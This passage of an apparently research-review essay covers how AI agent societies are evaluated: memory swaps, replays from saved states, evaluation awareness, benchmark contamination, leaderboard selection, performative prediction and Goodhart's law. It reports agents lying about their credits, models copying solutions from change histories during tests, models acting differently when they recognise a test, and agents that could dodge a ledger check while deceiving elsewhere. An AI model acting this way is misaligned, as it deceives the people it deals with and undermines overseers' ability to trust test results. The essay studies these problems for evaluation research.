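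Exchanging memories between agents is more revealing. Alisch and colleagues did this within one model, and Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, did it between models. Their agents worked through linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search. Partway through, a different model took over, along with the record of everything the first had done. For each habit, such as the length of search queries, the team calculated

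shift = (v_swap − v_own) / (v_source − v_own),

where v_own is the second model's average with its own history, v_source is the first model's, and v_swap is the second model's average with the first one's history. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the second model has fully adopted the habit. (The 60% shift that Alisch and colleagues found in personality scores would be 0.6 on this kind of scale.)

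In the shopping tasks, a large model from the Chinese Qwen family checked its work and mentioned the budget more often than a small Qwen model did. When the large model inherited the small one's history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model. The small model also picked up the large one's habits, and its results improved.

The more the two models differed in ability, the more the swap changed the second model's score, with a correlation of 0.93. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because both quantities subtract the second model's own score. Three unrelated scores with the same spread would already give a correlation of 0.5. The direct comparison of habits is more convincing, although Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the habits caused the change in scores.

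Summarising the history before handing it over greatly reduced the adoption of habits. This matters for longer evaluations because the AI Village and Vending-Bench scaffolds both condense an agent's past. An agent's drift depends partly on how its scaffold stores memories, so a finding under one scaffold may not hold under another.

Swapping models can't completely separate the effect of the model from the effect of the history, because a model produced that history. A model with a slight tendency to exaggerate fills its notes with exaggerations, which lead it to exaggerate more. If a more careful model inherits those notes and starts exaggerating, the notes are the immediate cause, but they exist because of the first model's tendency to exaggerate.

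### Continuing from a saved state

A swap changes an agent's whole history. To test a single event, evaluators can save a run and continue it several times from the same point. Restarting from the beginning would not isolate the event, because all the earlier conversations would change too. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) freezes a run just before the step in question and continues it in three versions: one unchanged, one with a single mechanism broken, and one with that mechanism repaired.

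Runs continued from the same point under the same conditions still diverge, because models pick words partly at random. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) measures this variation in an experiment on how a speaker's wording affects other agents. The experiment saves 30 social-deduction games, in which players try to identify hidden opponents, at the start of each game day. It then replays each day with one player's speech reworded, and also with nothing changed. The two unchanged replays for each player and day show how much the outcome varies by chance.

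To study why agents fail, *ReplayRCA* (2026) replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times, then restores the original action as a kind of placebo and lets the agent continue five more times. The difference in success rates is the estimated effect of the action. With five continuations, each success rate can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. *RippleCP* (2026), which compares matched continuations of coding agents, warns that the difference within a single pair can even change sign.

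A changed action may also turn out not to matter. *DriftGuard* (2026) therefore checks separately whether a memory alters the agent's next action and whether it affects security or task completion. An agent that reaches the same result with a different tool has drifted only by the first check.

Emergence World would suit this method. Its designers can switch off the live news and weather, and platforms such as the one in *WhatIf* (2026) can already resume a simulated society from any saved round. The designers could save the mixed town just before Kade's quarrel with Flora, then continue it 20 times with Kade's memory intact and 20 times with neutral memories.

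Forty continuations would still share the same first nine days. They could show how Kade tends to act after that particular history, but not how often such a history arises or what agents do in other towns. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) makes the general point that changing one factor from a saved state doesn't prove causation by itself, and that researchers must still repeat the runs and account for other possible causes. Researchers would need saved states from several towns to draw conclusions about towns in general.

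Most of these experiments used single agents or short games. Alisch and colleagues came closest to testing drift in a long-running society, with a memory swap in a world that had been running for days.

### Does the first week predict the rest?

If evaluators could predict outcomes from early logs, they could stop each run after a week and do more runs. Akkil and colleagues think this may be possible because, in their view, each town's outcome was essentially fixed within its first week. Two of the five towns can't be used to test this idea. All the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents died within the first week, so their early logs already contain the outcome.

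For the other three, the judge's daily totals allow a rough check. They overstate crime, as explained above, but cover every day. The projection below assumes that the average rate of the first seven dates continued through all 17.

| Town | Flags on first 7 dates | Projected total | Actual total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 249 | 605 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 127 | 308 | 600 |

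The order of the towns stayed the same, but three towns can be ordered in only six ways, so a random guess would be right one time in six. The projections were 41% too low for the Gemini town and 49% too low for the mixed one, and they missed the Claude agents' deceptions entirely. Early violence did not predict survival either. After a week, the Gemini town had about twice as many flags as the mixed town, yet it lost no agents and the mixed town lost seven.

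With one published run per town, the model's name is a simpler predictor, and it predicts the outcome perfectly. When Emergence ran an all-Grok town again, it ended on the fourth day like the first, which someone could have guessed without any logs. Early data are useful only if they predict outcomes better than the model's name does.

A proper test would need several runs of the same model that ended differently. Researchers would write down a prediction rule based on some of the runs, apply it to the first week of the others, and report how often it was right. Akkil and colleagues' unpublished repeat runs would be a start. But if those runs all ended the same way, as the team's description suggests, they would be of little use for testing early warning signs.

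### Do the agents know it is a test?

Even well-measured behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use if agents behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is in a test. Evaluators can look for it in what a model writes or in its internal activity, and the two methods give very different results.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. They started with 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two prompts and used the resulting direction as a probe. They then tried the probe on real conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark.

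The standard score for such a probe is the probability that it ranks a random test question as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7, which is well above chance, but it was picked from many layers, and some of the others did worse than guessing. Real conversations also differ from benchmark questions in style and subject, which could account for part of the result.

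The models rarely mentioned being in a test. The researchers collected 3,000 responses to the honesty questions from each model and had an LLM judge score them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). Between 0.2% and 6.1% of responses scored above zero, depending on the model, and nearly all of those showed only weak or ambiguous signs of awareness. At most 0.2% received a 3.

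The two measures also matched poorly on individual prompts. A prompt that the probe ranked as test-like was hardly more likely to make the model mention a test, and for most of the models the link was no stronger than with a random direction. Reading an agent's reasoning for phrases like "this is a test" may therefore miss most of what the model represents internally. The internal signal can still affect what models write, since the judge's average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points when the researchers pushed a model's activity towards the test side.

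This evidence is about whether models recognize tests. It doesn't show that recognition made their answers less honest or more careful. The best evidence for an effect on behavior is still Anthropic's experiment on Opus 4.6, in which the model behaved somewhat better with its internal signal for tests intact. Vending-Bench suggests that awareness of being tested can also make behavior worse.

Evaluators have warned that the newest models can tell when they are being tested, but few have reported how often this happens. METR reports "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol without saying how often it appeared. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often. Ulurmak and Kurban ask researchers who make claims about awareness to report the conditions, the scoring method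 and the number of responses they used. Many published claims lack these details, so it is hard to tell whether awareness is increasing.

Agents can also mistake a real setting for a simulation. In AI Village, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning: "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation." The date and the day count were correct, but the Village isn't a simulation, and its agents send emails to real people. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the agents assumed more often that they were in training or an evaluation, though she gives no figures. One phrase doesn't prove that Gemini believed it was in a simulation, since "simulation" may just have been its word for the project. If it did, it might have been less careful with strangers.

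Long runs give agents more opportunities to suspect that they are being tested. A simulated supplier may answer too quickly or repeat itself, and organisers may step in with instructions that no ordinary employer would give. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each day of concluding that it is in a test. Over 15 days, the chance that it reaches this conclusion at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. In a town of ten agents with independent chances, the probability that at least one reaches it is 95%, and that agent can tell the others. Once the conclusion is in an agent's notes, it can return in every later prompt, a problem that a short test starting from a blank memory doesn't have.

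Real settings also give an agent reasons to think that its work is real, such as a specific complaint from a stranger or a late delivery. A long run in a real shop may therefore make an agent less suspicious over time, while a long run in a simulation probably makes it more suspicious.

Evaluators could use saved states to test directly whether an agent's awareness of being in a simulation affects its behavior. They could continue the same run with different notes in the agent's memory: one that says the world is a simulation, one that says it is real, and one that is unrelated. If the agent lied equally often in all three cases, they would have less reason to worry about awareness. A difference would show that awareness can matter, but not how much it had affected the original run.

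### Can agents stand in for people?

Researchers sometimes use agent societies to draw conclusions about human ones, such as how rumours spread or how voters respond to a new rule. Li and Tao argue that agents alone can't yet support such conclusions. Developers mostly check whether an agent sounds like the person it is playing. But many ways of making decisions can produce equally plausible text, so an agent that sounds like a voter may not make decisions the way a voter would. It may also fill gaps in its description with stereotypes.

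Their other objection is that conversation is only part of what shapes a society. The same people may behave very differently under another voting system, pricing rule or method of ranking posts. If a simulation omits these rules or uses invented ones, its outcome may reflect the software more than the agents. The 98% approval in the Claude town, for example, may partly reflect Emergence World's voting procedure, so it would be a poor basis for conclusions about small communities.

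Altera's tax experiment is also weak evidence about people, because its agents had no families to support and developers train language models to follow written instructions. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of what these agents do, but it wouldn't make that estimate a better guide to taxpayers' behavior.

To justify a claim about people, researchers need to compare the agents with people. Matching a known pattern, such as how far a rumour spread, is some evidence, but the model's training data may have included that pattern. Stronger evidence would be a correct prediction of how a rule change affects people, made before anyone had tried it on them. Li and Tao also want results to hold when prompts are reworded in irrelevant ways, which is easier to test because it needs no human subjects.

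These objections don't apply when a study is about the agents themselves. A company that plans to let several agents trade with one another needs to know whether they will behave in the market as they did in the test, and it doesn't matter if they don't resemble human traders.

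## How does an evaluation change later systems?

Andon Labs' findings reportedly played a small part in how Anthropic trained Opus 4.8. Test results also reach later systems in other ways. Some are unintended, and most leave little evidence for outsiders to examine.

### Two uses of the same test

Observational and shaping evaluations differ in optimisation pressure, the degree to which developers select or train systems to do well on a measure. A purely observational evaluation involves none, because nobody uses its results to select or train systems. A shaping evaluation is meant for developers to improve their systems against.

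Evaluations meant for observing agents and those meant as targets for developers need nearly opposite things. Observers want a broad range of situations, room for surprises, and tasks unlike those in training. AI Village's organisers found the invented contact list because they hadn't decided in advance what to look for. A target for developers has to be public, clear about what counts as success, and stable enough that scores can be compared from year to year. Surprises make a target less useful because, if the town library burns down in one run but not in the next, a developer can't easily tell whether a change to the agents helped.

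The same test can be observational for one company and shaping for another, whatever its designers intended, and it can change from one to the other without anyone announcing it. Suppose a university runs Emergence World on four models and publishes a paper, while a developer runs the same town on ten versions of its next model and releases the version with the fewest crimes. The prompts, tools and indicators are identical, but only the developer has used the results to select a system. A low crime count is then weaker evidence about that developer's agents than about those of a company that never ran the town.

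### From a score to a system

The table lists six routes from a test to a later system, with rough speeds.

| Route | Who acts | How fast | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct reward | The developer's training team | Within one training run | Usually nothing |
| Choice between versions | The developer | Days or weeks | Often only the winner's score |
| Leaderboards and publicity | Customers and reporters, then developers | Months | Rankings and announcements |
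| Published material in training data | Whoever collects the data, often by accident | One or more model generations | Text that a model can reproduce |
| Release decisions | The developer's management | Around each release | A risk report, a delay or a restriction |
| Repair of a reported fault | The developer, or whoever runs the scaffold | A day for a prompt, months for a model | Sometimes an explanation |

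An evaluation changes later systems fastest when its scores are used directly as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any test that a program can score can supply this reward. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also used for reinforcement learning. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety used Harbor to test models on programming tasks, and a developer could use the same software to train on similar ones. Keeping some test questions secret gives limited protection, because a developer could still train on the benchmark's public tasks, which may closely resemble the secret ones. Moving from testing to training would therefore be easy, but this evidence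 doesn't show which companies have done it, and developers don't usually publish a list of their training tasks.

Runs that last for weeks are hard to use directly as a training reward. Emergence World produces one outcome per town every 15 days, so a hundred outcomes in a row would take over four years. A developer could instead pay to run a hundred towns at once, or reward single actions and ignore the town's final outcome. Still, results from long evaluations are more likely to influence later models through slower, indirect routes.

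### Twenty-seven private variants

Selection can change which system people get without changing any weights. A developer often finishes training with several versions of a model, tests them all, and releases one.

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. It let some companies test variants of their models anonymously and publish only the scores they chose. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled contests on the site between January and March 2025 and found ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.

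This practice raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because every score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation due to luck is about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 21 points too high on average.

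Real variants differ in quality, so a developer that picks the best-scoring one probably also gets a somewhat better model. Two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates in internal tests, scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report its size inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They had no access to the scores of Meta's variants, so they couldn't measure how much the practice helped Llama 4.

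Private testing also provides training data. When the team went from testing one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, the team trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, so most of the gain was specific to the kind of prompt the leaderboard uses.

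Most of the team worked at Cohere, which has an interest in the outcome because its own models are on the leaderboard. But others can easily repeat the test with two identical copies. The team recommends that the site publish every score, including those of abandoned variants, and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing all the scores wouldn't stop companies from selecting the best variant, but readers could take that selection into account.

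Software can also do the selecting. Weights & Biases' *Measuring Emergent Behavior in AI Agents*, a talk abstract from a company that sells machine-learning tools, describes systems that generate variants of an agent, run experiments on them, and use the results to make the next variants. A developer using such a system could choose among thousands of variants, which would make it much more likely that the chosen one scored well by luck.

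### A public target wears out

A leaderboard also affects developers who have no private access to it, because customers and reporters read the rankings. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard test of programming ability, and companies quoted their scores on it when they released models. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets the project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests.

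In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other companies to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the hidden tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentions, so a model can pass only by guessing the name or remembering it.

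That makes 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If the other 418 are sound and no model can properly solve the faulty ones, the highest legitimate score is about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so there was hardly any room for real improvement.

The second reason is that models had seen the answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce some fixes or task descriptions. Google's model, given only a task's identifier, produced the details of the fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for such leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

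This can happen without anyone cheating, because the projects and their fixes are public and developers collect public code as training data. It's also hard to draw an exact line between knowledge and leakage. In one task, GPT-5.2 recalled an option from the release notes of Django, a popular web framework, but an experienced Django programmer might remember that option too. Reproducing the exact text of a fix is a much clearer sign of leakage.

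OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so the best models must be passing some of them. They do so partly because some hidden tests accept incomplete work, and partly by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories during the test.

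Models were getting better at programming in general over this period, so the rise in scores doesn't show how hard developers worked on these benchmarks in particular. But public benchmarks often stop being useful. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had largely stopped distinguishing the best models. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on the page where it reports scores for the benchmark.

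### What could a model learn from published logs?

The logs of agent societies can also enter training data. Akkil and colleagues released their logs and prompts, and news sites reported the results. A later model could learn from this material how the town works, which tools exist, and which actions the evaluators count. That would be the same kind of leak that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

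A model might also learn how to behave from accounts of other agents. Every prompt in Emergence World names the agent's model. A future Claude agent trained on accounts of Claude agents that falsely claimed to be out of credits might imitate them. It might also do the opposite, since most of the accounts treat the lies as misconduct. We can't tell which from the SWE-bench findings, because recalling a fix is different from adopting a habit. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text, add accounts of misbehaving agents to one copy's data, and test both in situations that the accounts don't describe. A third copy, trained with accounts of well-behaved agents, would show whether the misconduct matters or whether any text about agents has the same effect.

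Evaluators can put a canary string in a file, a unique run of characters that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data. This offers only some protection, because developers have to look for the string, and a news article that retells the story won't contain it. A password is harder to get around, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

### Release decisions and repairs

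Developers use some scores to decide whether and how to release a model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked the benchmark to the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. Success at software engineering was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for a model's ability to act autonomously. A high score that would be welcome on a leaderboard can therefore be a reason for caution in a risk assessment.

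In such an assessment, the benchmark's faulty tests make a model look less capable than it is by rejecting correct solutions, while memorised solutions make it look more capable. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. The link to the framework shows that the company considered these scores among other evidence, but not that they ever changed a decision.

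Developers also repair faults that evaluators report. After Anthropic improved the shop agent in Project Vend, the agent did better in ordinary business but was still easy to manipulate. Newer models also arrived during the project, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fixing particular faults.

A repair can change the software around the model instead of the model itself. Akkil and colleagues recommend software that blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent decides, just as their town blocks voting outside the town hall. If the town blocked arson this way, the number of fires would drop to zero, but the agents would be as willing to start them as before. Anyone comparing scores from before and after a repair needs to know whether it changed the model or the software around it.

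### When a model changes its own data

Using a model can also change the conditions under which later models are evaluated. If agents begin to submit thousands of apps to Apple, as the CRUX experiment suggests they could, Apple may tighten its review, and a later agent with the same skill would then fail more often.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of feedback for models that make predictions. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a piece of data Z. A model is performatively stable if

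θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

At a fixed point of retraining, the developer deploys a model, collects the data that follow, trains on them, and gets the same model back.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. Suppose people would watch a certain video for 6 minutes regardless of the prediction, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. The site first predicts 6 minutes, and people watch for 9. It retrains and predicts 9, and they watch for 10.5. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 12, because 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. The prediction then matches the data exactly, even though the prediction itself causes half of the viewing time. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction* compares such stable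 points to echo chambers.

A stable model also needn't have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands on its favoured side with probability 0.7 + 0.25θ, and the model forecasts 0.5 + θ. Retraining settles at θ = 0.267, where the forecast and the true probability are both 76.7% and the average squared error is 0.179. At θ = 0.4, the model forecasts 90% and the true probability is 80%, but the error falls to 0.170 because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

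Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the model's influence on the data is small enough and the error function is smooth and bowl-shaped. The error functions that developers use to train language models don't meet the second condition. Hardt allows the influence to be large, under different assumptions. If each minute of predicted viewing added 1.2 minutes of actual viewing, ordinary retraining would push the prediction up without limit. A penalty on large predictions prevents this. With a penalty weight of 1, the prediction settles at 7.5 minutes for a video that people then watch for 15. The prediction is far too low, but the ranking of videos is still correct, because a video that people would watch half as long without any prediction also gets half the prediction. The ranking may be wrong if predictions influence some videos more than others.

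Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that developers train partly on text from earlier models. Suppose a bad habit appears in 2% of messages written by people and 30% of those written by the first agents. If each new model trains on an equal mix of human text and its predecessor's text, and reproduces the average rate, the rate falls to 16%, then 9%, then 5.5%, and approaches 2%. But people don't publish logs at random. If an agent's message with the bad habit is one and a half times as likely as its other messages to end up online, the rate settles just below 4%, nearly twice the human level.

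*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating these effects as Goodhart's law, which describes what happens to a measure when someone optimises it. A traffic forecast, for example, can change the traffic simply because drivers believe it, even if nobody is optimising the forecast.

### Should a test shape agents on purpose?

If programming and profit are the only clear public targets, developers will train agents to get better at those, and how agents treat one another will be a side effect. Vending-Bench suggests that a pure profit target can have bad side effects. Akkil and colleagues therefore want evaluators to track "what to optimize toward" as well as which behaviour to rule out.

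Their main example comes from the mixed town. On the twelfth day, Lovely, one of the two Claude-backed agents, published a statistical study of 2,110 logged actions. In it, Lovely made four predictions and gave each a probability, so that others could check them later. Lovely also cited four earlier papers by the town's agents, one of them by Kade. Akkil and colleagues don't vouch for the study's numbers, which are based on a sample of five, but they think a developer might want to encourage this kind of collaboration.

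They argue that evaluators should look at the things agents produce instead of a single number. This would be hard to turn into a training target, because training needs some way to rank one outcome above another. If developers count citations, agents can cite each other for no reason. If a language model rates the studies, the target becomes whatever that model rates highly.

Deliberate shaping makes more sense where people largely agree on what is right and a record can confirm it. For example, a developer could use Emergence World's ledger to reward agents for truthful statements about their own credits. The target would be clear and stable, and the developer would hope that agents also became more honest about things no ledger records.

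If developers train on every test they know of, a better score may only mean that the agents have adapted to the tests. Only a different test can show whether that happened, which is the best argument for keeping some evaluations purely observational. Observers can also find problems that nobody has thought of turning into a target. But their findings will eventually influence development. If AI Digest finds that agents are sending charities false testimonials, it would be wrong to keep quiet to preserve a clean test. Once it publishes the finding, developers may train against that fault, and later runs will be a weaker measure of honesty in general. Kapoor and colleagues even suggest using open-world evaluations to find tasks that agents can't yet do, as a first step towards new benchmarks, which would deliberately turn observations into targets.

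### Who chooses the target?

The choice of target for social behaviour is partly political, whereas most people agree on what a good result looks like in programming, even if the tests are faulty. Akkil and colleagues suggest that an economy is well-functioning and redistributive if its Gini coefficient is below 0.40 and more than one credit per agent changes hands voluntarily each day. None of the three towns with survivors had a Gini that low. Training agents to reach it would mean training them to redistribute wealth, and many people would not define a good economy that way.

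Companies currently make most of these choices. OpenAI selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, used the benchmark in its own risk policy, and later told the industry to stop reporting it. It published good reasons for that advice, and Artificial Analysis had turned against the benchmark's successor before OpenAI did. Still, it is odd that a company ranked by these tests has so much influence over which ones everyone uses.

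Chatbot Arena has its visitors judge the models, but people who enjoy comparing chatbots may not want what other users want. Companies also haven't had equal access to the visitors' votes and prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while about 30% went to 83 open-weight models combined.

The people affected by an agent's actions have had the least say in what evaluations measure. A Vending-Bench customer waiting for a refund would probably have chosen a different measure, as would the charities and journalists who received AI Village's emails.

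## Why does a measure fail when it is optimised?

Even a target that everyone agrees on can stop measuring what it stands for once developers select or train on it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Campbell's law similarly holds that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more reason others have to corrupt it.

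These sayings describe a tendency without explaining it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each could affect the indicators that evaluators compute for a society of agents.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the measure. If a developer tests ten versions in Emergence World and releases the one with the fewest crimes, that version may be more law-abiding than the others, but it probably also had a lucky run in which no feud started. Its crime count will probably be higher in a second run. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because no measure is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls regressional Goodhart the easiest of the four types to address, since one can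 estimate the error and correct for it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. A wind gauge may be accurate in normal weather but read too low in a hurricane. Similarly, if most towns approve between 40% and 80% of proposals, a higher approval rate within that range may well go with better cooperation. But a rate of 98%, as in the Claude town, may mean that the agents approve whatever anyone proposes. *Embedded Agency* points out that this failure is harder to foresee, because the change can be sharp and ordinary cases give no sign of it. The upper limit of the "healthy band" for approval in Emergence World guards against this failure.

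In causal Goodhart, the developer changes the value of a measure without changing what it is supposed to measure. A teacher, for example, can raise pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, a developer could instruct agents to vote against every fourth proposal. Approval would then be 75%, inside the healthy band, but the agents would deliberate no more than before.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the (possibly untrue) story of British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to gain credits, and which knows that evaluators check its claims about its balance against the ledger, can lie about something else. The count of verified deceptions then falls, even though the agent deceives others as much as before.

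The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about the regressional kind, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be useful. The first objection has some force, because in the regressional case the measure was already just as inaccurate before anyone used it to choose.

The distinctions still matter in practice, because repeating the run helps against luck but not against an agent that avoids the ledger. However, Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a symptom isn't enough to identify the mechanism. For example, if confirmed lies fall after training and unconfirmed ones rise, the agent may be avoiding the check on purpose, or training may have reinforced the lies that went unpunished without the agent representing the check.

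### How much of the best score is real?

To calculate the regressional effect, suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The errors then vary as much as true quality does.

The variances of quality and error add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead, and the winner's true quality is about 1.8 above average.

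More generally, if quality has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and the two have covariance *c*, the share of a high score that is real is on average

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

Majka and El-Mhamdi derive this share for very hard selection when quality varies more than the error. If the errors are independent and vary as much as quality does, *c* is 0 and *a* equals *b*, so the share is one half. It would be 80% if the errors had a quarter of the variance of quality.

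Whether one half is a bad result depends on whether the developer wants to estimate the winner's quality or to find a good candidate. The score is twice as high as it should be, so it is a poor estimate. But the developer still found a candidate 1.8 above average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect measure. A measure that is half noise therefore gives 71% of the possible improvement.

The score is much less useful for comparing the top candidates. Its correlation with true quality is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1%, because those candidates have similar scores and differ mostly in how lucky they were. As selection becomes stricter, the correlation approaches zero, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that it does so extremely slowly. Meanwhile, the winner's true quality continues to rise. Majka and El-Mhamdi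 call this combination "benign".

### When rare errors are enormous

Very large errors almost never happen when errors follow a bell curve, but the errors in agents' scores may not follow one. For instance, an agent could find a bug that stops its crimes from being logged, and then get an excellent score regardless of what it does.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the same candidates has a fault that adds 10 points to its score without affecting its quality. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of ten, the winner's true quality averages 1.1. With 100 candidates it averages 1.6. With 1,000 it drops to 1.0, because the pool now usually includes a faulty candidate, which wins regardless of its quality.

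In this example, the damage shrinks again as the pool grows. Among 100,000 candidates, about 100 have the fault. Because the fault always adds exactly 10 points, the best of those 100 tends to win, and the winner's average quality rises back to 1.8. If errors have no typical maximum, a larger pool keeps producing larger faults, and the size of the fault determines which candidate wins.

The tail of a distribution describes how probable very large values are. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. Under a power law, for example, doubling *x* divides that probability by about the same number however large *x* is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens when a measure is optimised under several combinations of quality and independent error.

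| True quality | Error | Effect of ever harder selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | Quality keeps rising |
| Has a maximum | Exponential | Quality rises, then levels off |
| Has a maximum | Power law | Quality rises, then falls back to average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide to quality |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Among top candidates, higher scores go with lower quality |

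*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting candidates with a measure whose error is independent of their quality. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of the selected candidates returns to the average of the whole pool as selection gets stronger. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without limit.

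How strongly one can select on a score before it does harm varies greatly. When quality has a maximum and errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their examples where quality also follows a power law, harm appeared only when about one in four million candidates was selected.

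If errors are independent of quality, selection may bring no improvement, but it can't leave the developer worse off than choosing at random, because a better candidate is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold. Selection can do worse than random only if the errors are largest where quality is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the selected candidates get worse without limit even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. This condition is plausible for agents, since those that commit the most crimes gain the most from a gap in the log.

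They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The developer's measure was wrong only about how strongly past recommendations changed the user's tastes, and its correlation with the user's real satisfaction was 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the system. The version with the highest measured score had a real satisfaction score of 986, while the best version had 56,539. This toy example shows that a correlation of 0.8 guarantees little when someone chooses the version with the highest measured score, though they don't claim it proves anything about real systems.

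The rule about tails holds only for independent errors, so developers cannot rely on checking the tail of the error alone. In a dependent case that Majka and El-Mhamdi studied, a lighter tail made quality fall faster.

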